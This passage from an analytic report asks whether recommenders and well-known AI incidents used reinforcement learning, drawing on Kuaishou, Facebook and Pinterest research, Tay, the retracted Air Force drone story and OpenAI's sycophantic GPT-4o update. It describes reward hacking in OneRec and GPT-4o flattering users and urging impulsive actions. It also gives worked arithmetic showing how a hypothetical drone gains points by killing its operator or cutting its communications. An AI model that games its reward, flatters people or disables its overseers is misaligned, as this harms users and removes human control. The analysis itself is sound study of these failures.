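A separate controller, not the policy, determined how many notifications went out. It adjusted the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's. RL might therefore have caused a 2018 complaint about which notifications Facebook sent, but probably not a complaint that it sent too many.

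Facebook trained a similar network on several weeks of data for notifications to people who manage pages. Facebook's announcement also lists streaming video quality and "M suggestions" among Horizon's uses.

Gauci and colleagues say RL replaced supervised learning for "certain types of notifications" but do not name the types. They call the live gain "significant" without giving its size, and they do not report the discount factor, the reward weights or whether more people turned notifications off. The evidence that Facebook used full RL is strong, but without the discount factor nobody outside the company can work out how far into the future the system optimized.

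### Kuaishou's reward for a quick return

Kuaishou's engineers wanted to improve retention, the share of users who come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an RL policy that sets the weights on supervised predictions, like the one in another short-video app described earlier. The policy takes the user's profile and recent behaviour as input and picks eight weights, each between 0 and 4. The system then shows the six videos with the highest scores. When the user returns, the log records the time away.

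Training looks for the policy that minimises

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time away after the current session, T₂ the time away after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95 and applies once per session, not once per video. The time away 20 sessions later still counts about 0.36 times as much as the first. For somebody who opens the app three times a day, 20 sessions take about a week, whereas YouTube's 2018 system looked 4 to 10 hours ahead.

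People also stay away for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as work or a holiday. The engineers reduced this noise by dividing the length of each absence by its predicted length, and they trained separate policies for frequent and infrequent users. Because return times are known only hours or days later, they also gave immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, which trained the policies to increase immediate engagement as well as bring users back quickly.

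In a live test, the control group got weights from a standard search method that does not use RL. After 100 days, the RL group opened the app 0.45% more often, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. Kuaishou then fully launched the system.

Cai and colleagues also varied the discount factor, γ, using a simulator built from public Kuaishou data rather than real users. With a simpler version of the method, next-day retention was 59.6% at γ = 0 and 60.1% at γ = 0.9. The method already counted the time until the next visit at γ = 0, so the half-point difference comes from taking later visits into account.

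### Relationships between viewers and authors

Kuaishou's engineers later applied RL to the relationship between a viewer and a video's author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) describes a system in which the next state occurs when the same viewer next interacts with the same author, which may be weeks later. Separate networks estimate the long-term value of clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts. The policy's action is a weight that raises or lowers the video's existing ranking score.

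Kuaishou cannot store a full history for every pair of viewer and author. Its engineers could match an interaction with the pair's previous one only 47% of the time, so they trained a supervised network to predict the next state and used its predictions in the Q-learning. As a result, some of the later events that the system credits to an early video are predictions.

In November and December 2024, Kuaishou tested the method on 20% of its short-video users. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, or about five seconds a day for someone who watches for an hour, and weekly retention rose by 0.021%. Li and colleagues write that even a 0.02% gain in retention reflects "millions of additional active users". This looks too high, because the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), another Kuaishou paper, gives 400 million daily users, and 0.021% of 400 million is 84,000.

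### RecoMind's comparison of long-term and immediate value

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. The researchers work at Pinterest but describe the test site only as a video streaming platform. They first trained a supervised model to predict whether a user would watch a video, save it, hide it or leave, then used it to simulate users. An RL policy showed videos to these simulated users, and its reward was the predicted chance that they would save each video. With a discount factor of 0.75, a save ten videos later counted only about 6% as much as an immediate one.

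The live test involved 40 million users. The control group saw videos ranked by their predicted chance of an immediate save, while the other group saw videos ranked by Q, the expected discounted total of saves from that point on.

| Outcome | Change with RL |
|---|---|
| Videos watched | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +3.69% |
| Sessions with at least 10 interactions | +4.71% |

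This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the planning horizon. Both groups' rankings used only saves, both models chose from videos supplied by the same retrieval system, and the RL network started from the supervised model's parameters. However, the RL network also had extra training in the simulator. Training another version there with a discount factor of 0 would have shown how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

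The reward counted only saves, but watching rose by more than saving. A likely reason is that a user who leaves can't save anything else. Suppose video A has a 3% chance of a save and a 40% chance of ending the session. Video B has a 2.5% chance of a save and a 20% chance of ending the session. If the user stays, later saves are worth 0.06:

video A: 0.030 + 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.06 = 0.057

video B: 0.025 + 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.06 = 0.061

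The greedy ranker picks A and the RL policy picks B. In this way, a reward for saving videos can teach a policy to keep people in the app.

### Why the effects differ so much

RecoMind's 15.81% is about 120 times Kuaishou's 0.131%, but the two tests measured different things against different baselines. RecoMind's control group had a ranker based only on saves, which left plenty of room to increase watching. Kuaishou's control group presumably had the app's normal ranking, which already took watch time into account and may even have included the RL system from 2023.

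RecoMind's policy also set the whole order of the candidates, while Kuaishou's policy adjusted scores from an existing ranker. And the number of ten-second watches can rise much faster than total watch time. A user who replaces one 60-second video with four 15-second ones has four times as many ten-second watches but the same total watch time.

The Kuaishou method had a far larger effect on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, where viewers can send gifts to streamers. It raised total revenue there by 38.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 60%. Only about one in 10,000 training examples included a gift, so a few generous viewers could change revenue a lot. The size of a gain is therefore poor evidence of how far ahead a system plans.

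### Recommenders tuned with RL after pretraining

Many newer recommenders borrow their training from chatbots. Kuaishou's OneRec represents each video as a short sequence of codes and generates the codes of a video to recommend, much as a language model generates words. It first learns from logs which videos people watched, which is supervised learning. RL then adjusts the model:

1. For 1% of users, the model generates 512 candidate videos each.
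2. A reward model, trained on logged behaviour such as clicks and likes, gives each video a score r.
3. Training compares each score with the others in the group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The model becomes more likely to generate videos with a positive A and less likely to generate those with a negative one.

If three videos score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their values of A are about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, so training favours the third. The formula has no term for what the user does after the video. OneRec's RL is therefore closer to a contextual bandit than to full RL, although it experiments mainly on a reward model rather than on users.

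In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues also write that OneRec and similar systems align the recommender with the ranker that scores its output, without optimising long-term reward. *OneMall* (2026) describes this arrangement for Kuaishou's shopping service, where the ranking model supplies the reward for training the retrieval model.

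The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of the recommender whose RL stage was changed to use real user feedback directly. The engineers saw larger gains when the data included responses to OneRec's own recommendations. It would be accurate to say that this version "learned from how users reacted", but that would not show that the system planned ahead.

Kuaishou's search ranking also combines supervised learning with reinforcement learning (RL). *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that chooses weights for supervised predictions and gets one reward per search. The reward depends partly on a supervised forecast of whether the user will rephrase the query and how soon they will search again. The live baseline already used RL, so the 0.611% gain in watch time is over another RL method.

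### Papers that use RL without planning ahead

*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning with RL had become standard practice for generative recommenders by November 2026. In the common setup it studies, the model proposes 16 items, gets a reward if one matches the next item in the log, and gets penalties for the others. This setup uses an RL algorithm, but its target is much the same as in supervised learning.

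Training a recommender with reinforcement learning (RL) can make it less likely to suggest products that customers might want. Suppose a log shows that a customer bought printer paper, and the model suggests paper and ink. Training penalises the ink, even though the customer might well have wanted it, and the penalty also makes the model less likely to suggest ink to similar customers. On a dataset of office products, RL improved accuracy in the first ten results but reduced the share of test cases with the right item among the top 500 from 52.84% to 47.69%. If a product disappears from a shop's recommendations after such an update, RL may really be the cause.

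Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024), in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, studied a supervised recommender that improved when an RL task was added to its training. They replaced the RL task with a simple supervised one, predicting how many items the user had already interacted with. On one shopping dataset, the recommender put the item a customer bought in its top five 16.0% of the time with no extra task, 19.2% with RL and 19.8% with the replacement. Because the replacement worked about as well, RL had probably helped the model to represent users' histories rather than to plan.

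Matveev and colleagues' own system aims for long-term reward. It extends YouTube's REINFORCE method to correct for several later choices as well as the current one. For each music track, the reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction played, with a discount factor of 0.9 over the session. In tests on a public dataset, the system had a higher estimated total reward than models trained to predict the next track. The method is full RL, but the tests used logged data, so they do not show that any listener received its recommendations.

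### How far "most feed ranking is supervised" holds in 2026

| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, some notifications | November 2018 | Full RL, horizon unknown | High | Gauci and colleagues |
| Kuaishou feed, weights | 2023 | Full RL over supervised predictions | High | Cai and colleagues |
| Kuaishou feed, viewer-author scores | Late 2024 | Full RL, in a test | High | Li, Gao and colleagues |
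| Unnamed video platform, ranking | By 2025 | Full RL, in a test | High | Ben Ayed and colleagues |
| Kuaishou, OneRec | June 2025 | Supervised pretraining, then one-step RL | High | *OneRec Technical Report* |
| Kuaishou search, weights | By August 2026 | Close to a contextual bandit | Medium | Zhou, Dai and colleagues |
| Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest, candidate generation | By November 2026 | Supervised pretraining, then RL or preference tuning; live use varies | Low | Chen, Yang and colleagues |

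The claim that most feed ranking is supervised still fits X, whose August 2026 code combined supervised predictions using weights set by staff. It no longer fits Kuaishou well, because Kuaishou had switched to RL for choosing the weights by 2023. YouTube engineers called their watch-page ranking model "an RL model" in February 2026, but the model's horizon is unknown. Pinterest used a contextual bandit to choose two of the weights in its home feed. Public records do not show what Facebook's News Feed or TikTok used in 2026.

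The systems that use RL also rely heavily on supervised models. These models predict the likes and watch time that Kuaishou's policy weighs, score OneRec's videos and simulate RecoMind's users. "Most feed ranking is supervised" is therefore a reasonable description of how platforms predict behaviour, but a less reliable one of how they combine those predictions into a final order.

The change may be greatest in candidate generation, where Chen, Yang and colleagues list RL or preference tuning in systems on four platforms besides Kuaishou. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, and *OneMall* treats it as an approximate form of RL. The list overstates live use, because the engineers behind one of the Taobao systems found that RL added little and had not deployed it.

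OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main feeds in June 2025, so an investigator examining one person's feed from that month would need to know which system produced it.

### The record of harm

The New York Times story about YouTube is probably the best-known attempt to link a harm to a confirmed RL recommender, but most of the events it describes happened before the first record of RL at YouTube. The clearest accounts of unwanted effects from the systems described here come from their operators.

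The *OneRec Technical Report* states that after the first round of RL, more than half of the code sequences the model generated did not correspond to any video. Engineers added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95%. In another test, a change to the training raised the predicted viewing rate, which was the reward, by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model scored better without achieving what the score stood for, as happened more severely in OpenAI's boat race.

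When engineers didn't filter its output, OneRec also showed users many more videos from content farms, which repost and recut other people's clips. The report doesn't say whether RL or the supervised pretraining caused this. Engineers reduced the reward for these videos once their share exceeded a set limit, and exposure to them fell by 9.59% with no loss of watch time.

The small number of recorded harms could mean that the systems are fairly safe. Their effects on average behaviour are often small, and engineers limited what some policies could change. Facebook's controller held down the number of notifications, and Kuaishou's policy could set weights only between 0 and 4. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If 1% of typical users accounted for the whole 0.45% rise in how often people opened Kuaishou, those users would be opening it 45% more often.

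Outsiders would struggle to detect such a group. They do not know who received RL recommendations and who was in the control group, so they cannot compare the two. In RecoMind's case, they also do not know which platform to study.

The companies had the randomised groups they needed to look for harm, but their published results mostly cover activity, viewing, retention and revenue. Ben Ayed and colleagues also report no change in diversity or fairness, but give no figures. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of user satisfaction, which is questionable because a user who reopens the app because they can't stop scrolling shortens the time between visits just as much as one who returns for a cookery lesson.

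Lack of study therefore seems to explain the thin record better than safety does, and outsiders can't easily do the missing studies because they lack access. Kuaishou could start by comparing how often people in the two groups opened the app between midnight and 5 a.m., using data it probably already has. It could also ask both groups whether they wanted to spend less time on the app.

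## Tay, the Air Force drone story and GPT-4o compared

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a few days later it said a change in the training reward had probably contributed. The evidence is much weaker for two older stories about AI that learned to misbehave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist tweets within hours of its release in 2016, but Microsoft's apology did not explain how Tay learned. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator to gain points, then said that the Air Force had never run the simulation.

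### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Some users sent Tay inflammatory messages, and Tay started posting racist and sexual ones. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times. This timeline comes from the AI Incident Database's *Report 1374*, a copy of Wikipedia's 2020 article on Tay.

On 30 March Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until Microsoft took it down again. The repeated tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so the bot was probably replying to itself under a fixed rule that sent this message to users who tweeted too quickly.

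Many of the offensive tweets came from users who exploited Tay's "repeat after me" function. According to the Wikipedia article, the public doesn't know whether engineers built this function in or Tay learned it from conversation. A built-in version would have been a rule, since copying a sentence requires no training. Other offensive tweets did not involve the function. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated such tweets itself.

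Other parts of Tay look hand-written. Ars Technica found that Tay gave "safe, canned answers" on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. It also sent several people almost identical tweets criticising Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The Washington Post's Abby Ohlheiser suspected that Microsoft staff had started to edit Tay's tweets.

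Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, gave the company's explanation in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He mentioned filters, user studies and stress tests, but did not identify the vulnerability or describe any training method or reward. When he wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", he more likely meant friendly and hostile conversations than reward and punishment.

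Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay's language on anonymised public data. It also reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

Neither Lee's statement nor the Wikipedia article attributes Tay's behaviour to reinforcement learning (RL). The article cites the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who thought Tay was mimicking offensive users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses Tay in its chapter on rogue AIs, which it defines as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". The chapter heading is not evidence of how Microsoft trained Tay, though a reader might conclude from it that Tay had learned to pursue a goal.

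At least three designs would explain why Tay repeated an insult that hundreds of people had sent it.

| Possible design | Why Tay posts the insult | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A store of phrases | A written rule reuses phrases that users often send | Rule-based system |
| A model trained to predict replies | People in the training data now use the insult | Supervised learning |
| A model trained to get attention | Tay tried the insult once and got 300 replies, against two for a remark about the weather | Contextual bandit or full RL |

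The insult spreads through what people send to Tay in the first two designs, and through how people react to Tay's own tweets in the third. On 23 March users were sending insults and reacting to Tay's at the same time, so even a complete archive of its tweets might not reveal which design Microsoft used. The model may also not have changed at all during those 16 hours. Like X's Phoenix ranker, it could have had fixed parameters and responded to the current conversation.

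The training method for the part of Tay that learned from users cannot be determined. Imitation is the simplest explanation, and RL was rare in deployed products, but Lee wrote only that Microsoft expected the AI to improve "through increased interaction", which fits learning from a reward as well as it fits imitation. A short description of Tay's training from Microsoft could still settle the question.

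### The drone that never flew

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the drone story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the society's written summary. In the story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes said no, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so the drone killed the operator. When trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to contact it.

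This is a description of RL in all but name. Hamilton spoke of points, and the society's writers added that training had "reinforced" the drone's preference for destroying missile sites. (Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) attributes that whole sentence to Hamilton, although in the summary it is the writers' paraphrase.)

*Как понимать сообщение полковника ВВС США о бунте искусственного интеллекта* ("How to understand the US Air Force colonel's report of an artificial intelligence revolt"), an article from the Russian news agency Regnum, explicitly attributes the drone's reported behaviour to reinforcement learning. In it, Stanislav Ashmanov, who runs a neural network company, compared the drone to programs that play games for points. He said such games use "reinforcement learning systems", which often find loopholes that would not occur to a human player.

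The story fits how RL works, which probably helped people believe it. Suppose a mission has ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. An obedient drone gets 7 points. If the simulation lets the drone fire unless the operator says no, a drone that kills the operator first gets 10. A 5-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that score to 5, so obeying is best again. But destroying the communications tower also stops the operator's orders from reaching the drone, and it carries no penalty, so the drone still gets 10.

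Attacking the operator or the tower earns no points by itself, so a contextual bandit would not learn to do either. Full RL could, because it can credit an action with the points from later strikes. The drone would also have to try each attack during training, in a simulation where the operator and the tower were possible targets.

Whether killing the operator would help the drone's score depends on what the simulation does when the operator gives no answer. If each strike needs the operator's approval, killing the operator reduces the score to 0. The summary's phrase "final go/no go" suggests such a rule. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval could have attacked without it, and why the programmers penalized attacks on their own side instead of making them impossible.

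### How the story and its correction spread

Snippets of the society's summary circulated on Twitter, and the press picked up the story on 1 June. Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* preserves the headline and opening of Vice's article from that day. National newspapers covered the story on 2 June, including The Irish Times in *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023).

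Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek corrected the story the same day, saying, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Navy Times, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. He said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" but called the result "a plausible outcome".

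Stefanek also said that people had taken Hamilton's comments "out of context". That is unconvincing, because the summary quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and no context would make this a hypothetical. Hamilton's own explanation is more convincing. An Air Force spokesperson later complained to DefenseScoop about "inaccurate reporting" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, 2023), but the first reports had mostly repeated what the society published.

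Many outlets corrected themselves quickly. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* now includes Hamilton's retraction, and the blogger Willison (2023) added an update below his quotation from the summary. The War Zone changed its headline, though the page's URL still contains the words "went full terminator".

The correction did not reach everyone. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false on 5 June after an Instagram video had repeated it. TweakTown kept its headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, though the article reports the denial near the end. The Mexican broadcaster TV Azteca tells the story as fact in *Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano*, although the page includes a tweet from 3 June saying only that such a drone *could*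 kill its operator.

Regnum reported the denial but suggested that the Pentagon was backtracking after the story had spread worldwide. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who distrusted the military's use of AI. He said "the damage was done" even though the retractions came quickly.

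Hamilton, who commanded the operations group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, withdrew the claim himself. Some doubt about the Air Force's denial was reasonable at first because, as The War Zone pointed out, a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) concluded that no evidence remained for the original story, since its only source had retracted it. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force had run or identify who devised the thought experiment.

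Experts still disagreed about whether the drone scenario could happen. Shanahan thought it couldn't have happened as described, while Hamilton called it plausible. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that RL agents often do surprising things, usually because they take directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system", and rarely because they understand enough to turn against a controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

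Real cases like the Tetris program probably made the drone story easier to believe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that RL agents "routinely uncover exploits and loopholes in reward functions", but that such anecdotes often circulate informally and never become documented case studies. People used to hearing true stories informally have little reason to ask for documentation of an invented one. The drone story is a fair illustration of how a badly designed reward might fail, as long as the teller says it was a thought experiment.

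### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

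OpenAI says it trains such updates by starting with a model that has already learned from a large body of data and fine-tuning it on examples of ideal responses, which is supervised learning. Then it uses RL. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users had rated only old answers, so OpenAI presumably trained a supervised model to predict how they would rate the new answers written during training, though its account doesn't mention one.

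An invented example shows how an extra reward can change what a model learns. A user asks whether to spend all her savings on opening a candle shop. The main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the rating signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

frank answer: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering answer: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

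If the rating signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.75 against 0.65 for the other. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the rating signal has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI does not give the weights it used, but believes the April changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI could not repair GPT-4o just by changing a weight, the way Facebook could with its feed. Restoring the earlier version was faster than retraining the model.

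OpenAI describes each reward as rating a single response. By the definitions used here, this stage is closer to a contextual bandit than to full RL, because a response gets no credit for whether the user comes back the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first statement, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to please people in the moment, but not that it planned to keep them coming back.

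The records support these verdicts:

| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, canned answers | March 2016 | Rule-based system | Medium | AI Incident Database |
| Tay, "repeat after me" | March 2016 | Cannot be determined | None | AI Incident Database |
| Tay, learning from users | March 2016 | Cannot be determined | None | Microsoft |
| Air Force drone | May 2023 | No system existed | High | Hamilton's retraction, Full Fact |
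| GPT-4o, last stage of training | April 2025 | RL with a reward for each response | High | OpenAI |

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o gives the training method, the added reward and the release date of the resulting model. Microsoft's account of Tay gives dates but not the training method. Hamilton's drone story included a reward and a behaviour that fitted it, but it didn't describe a real system.

### How much of the flattery came from the reward

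Even in GPT-4o's case, which is documented, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery came from RL. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment is that each of these changes "may have played a part" and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

Some of the other changes could have made the model more flattering without any reward. Memory affects an answer when the model writes it. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The fresher data might have entered through supervised training. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the problem may partly predate the update.

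The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the rating signal was. The second says that the April update introduced it as an additional reward. The first says that OpenAI teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as if this were normal practice. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

OpenAI's tests before the release can't settle the question because none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly "off", but a small group of users in an A/B test liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to win those ratings would probably do well whether or not its advice was good.

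Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. Later accounts left out much of the second statement's caution. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' ratings. It also attributes the weakening of the other rewards to the rating signal alone, whereas OpenAI blamed the combination of changes.

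The withdrawal reversed all the changes at once, so it does not show which change or combination of changes was responsible. Testing each change alone would not be enough either, since OpenAI says that each had looked beneficial individually. With three changes, the company would need to compare eight versions of the model, one for every combination, and count how often each endorsed plans like the candle shop. Neither of its accounts includes such a comparison.

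## How incident databases record the technique

Few companies explain, as OpenAI did, how they trained a system that went wrong, so readers who want to know may turn to an incident database. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database's editors count any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). An entry therefore doesn't prove that the system used AI, let alone a particular kind of AI.

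The database also hosts taxonomies, which are schemes for classifying incidents. Outside groups contribute many of the labels and, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, are responsible for them.

### How an incident gets its label

The taxonomy most concerned with technique is called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it to record what a system was for, how it worked and what technically went wrong. News reports usually make the goal clear but often leave out the method, so annotators may infer it:

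1. They read the reports and label the goal, such as translation.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal.
3. They gather what experts know about such systems.
4. They choose a likely method, using the reports, the methods recorded for the earlier incidents and the expert knowledge.
5. They look up earlier incidents with the same method.
6. They choose likely failure causes in the same way.

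Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it probably applies. They also attach passages from the reports and a comment giving their reasons.

The first batch covered 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database. The annotators were researchers and engineers at PhD level, but they marked 51.32% of their labels as only "potential". Each incident had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, which implies about 304 labels in all, 156 of them "potential". Goals are nearly always known, and if every goal label was "known", about 61% of the method and failure-cause labels were "potential".

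Inferring a system's method from its goal is more reliable for some systems than for others. Software that recognises faces in photographs very probably uses a neural network, but a feed's method is hard to infer from its goal. Facebook's feed used a hand-written formula in 2010 and supervised predictions in 2018, and by 2023 Kuaishou's feed used RL to set its weights.

### How one wrong label could spread

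Suppose a database has four incidents involving feeds, and one is labelled "reinforcement learning" (RL) because a newspaper called the feed "self-learning". More feed incidents then arrive with no technical detail. If annotators give each new incident the method label of a randomly chosen earlier one, the expected share labelled RL stays at 25%. By the sixteenth incident, an average of four would be labelled RL, all because of the newspaper's wording.

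Real annotators are more careful than this. But if the reports contain no technical evidence, they have little with which to correct the error.

Mislabelling the method could then lead an annotator to record the wrong cause. In step 5, an annotator who has labelled a feed as RL would look up other RL incidents and might find OpenAI's boat race, in which the reward function was faulty. The annotator might then list a faulty reward as a potential cause, even though the feed never had a reward.

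The comments and the word "potential" offer some protection against errors spreading from one label to another, and annotators can downgrade a label later. Pittaras and McGregor do not report any such errors, but their workflow has no rule against using one "potential" label as evidence for the next.

### The flash crash and YouTube Kids entries

The AI Incident Database dates the flash crash to 8 May 2010, although one of the passages its annotator quoted gives the correct date, 6 May.

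The entry also alleges that Navinder Sarao, Waddell & Reed and Barclays Capital "developed and deployed an AI system". Sarao's program was separate from the one that Barclays reportedly supplied to Waddell & Reed, though the wording suggests that the three built one system together. The same wording appears in other entries with different names, so the website probably inserts names into a standard sentence. The allegation is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the software and found AI.

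The entry's GMF classification lists "regression" as a potential technology. The annotator supported this label with two passages, one giving the time and length of the crash and the other reporting that market makers stopped automatically taking the other side of trades. Neither passage describes a model fitted to data, which regression requires. The annotator cautioned that the label "is valid only if prices were automatically suggested by the software".

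Waddell & Reed's program fails that test because its 9% rule ignored price. The test is also too weak, since software can suggest prices by a fixed rule, as Sarao's did. GMF's "conditional logic" label would be closer to what both programs did. The entry's 30 reports include the regulators' findings, which explain the 9% rule.

A language model added further labels, including "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and "intentional". These labels fit Sarao's spoofing but not Waddell & Reed's sale. Sixteen of the 30 reports date from 2015, the year of Sarao's arrest, which may explain the emphasis on fraud. None of the entry's labels mentions reinforcement learning.

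The annotation of *Incident 1* in the AI Incident Database is more cautious. The incident concerns disturbing videos that children found in the YouTube Kids app. The annotator quoted a passage about how the app filters and suggests videos, but used it only as evidence for two goals, content recommendation and content search. The annotator cited no evidence for any technology and did not guess at one.

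That restraint was sensible, because one technology label could not have covered everything in the entry. Its 14 reports run from 2015 to 2018, when YouTube was rebuilding its main recommender, and they describe human moderators and filters as well as recommendations. But the lack of evidence doesn't show whether the annotator looked for the method and failed to find it or never looked.

### How many incidents have an RL label

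The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists only the five most common labels in each field. In 2026 they were:

| Known technology | Incidents | Potential technology | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual object detection | 74 | Convolutional neural network | 39 |
| Image segmentation | 50 | Transformer | 33 |
| Convolutional neural network | 47 | Regression | 24 |
| Face detection | 36 | Visual object detection | 22 |
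| Distributional learning | 26 | Conditional logic | 20 |

Reinforcement learning is in neither list, so it can be a known technology in at most 26 incidents and a potential one in at most 20, and the true numbers could be zero. The page is no evidence that the database contains many RL failures.

The database doesn't show how often RL causes harm. In 2024 only 188 of its more than 750 incidents had GMF labels, according to Paeth and colleagues. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) also warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. A self-driving car that hits something makes the news, but a feed's slow effect on what people read may never be recorded as an incident.

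Annotators using the first taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also recorded techniques, in tags they wrote themselves. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows that the most common tag was "machine learning", with 19 incidents, followed by "facial recognition" and "open-source" with six each. "Machine learning" covers three of the four kinds of system described here, and "open-source" is not a technique.

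CSET's second taxonomy recorded the technique better. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page suggests entries such as "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning" and "rules". It warns annotators that they will probably lack the information, and tells them to write "unclear" when they do. Annotators also record whether the incident involved AI at all, choosing "maybe" if they can't easily tell AI from a rule-based system. Two people classified each incident independently. But CSET covered only about 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 before stopping.

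Even a genuine RL case can be hard to find by technique. The boat race is *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, and its title includes "Reinforcement Learning". But on a test copy of the database's website, the techniques field contains only "Universe software", the name of OpenAI's training platform, and reinforcement learning is listed under applications. The summary there also wrongly describes the boat as a plane that "flew circles around an island".

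The live entry lists OpenAI as having allegedly "deployed" the system and been harmed by it, and a language model labelled the incident "post-deployment". The incident was a research experiment in a video game. Anyone counting RL failures among deployed products would have to remove this entry by hand.

### Databases classified by language models

Two other projects rely on language models for most of their classification, and neither has a field for technique.

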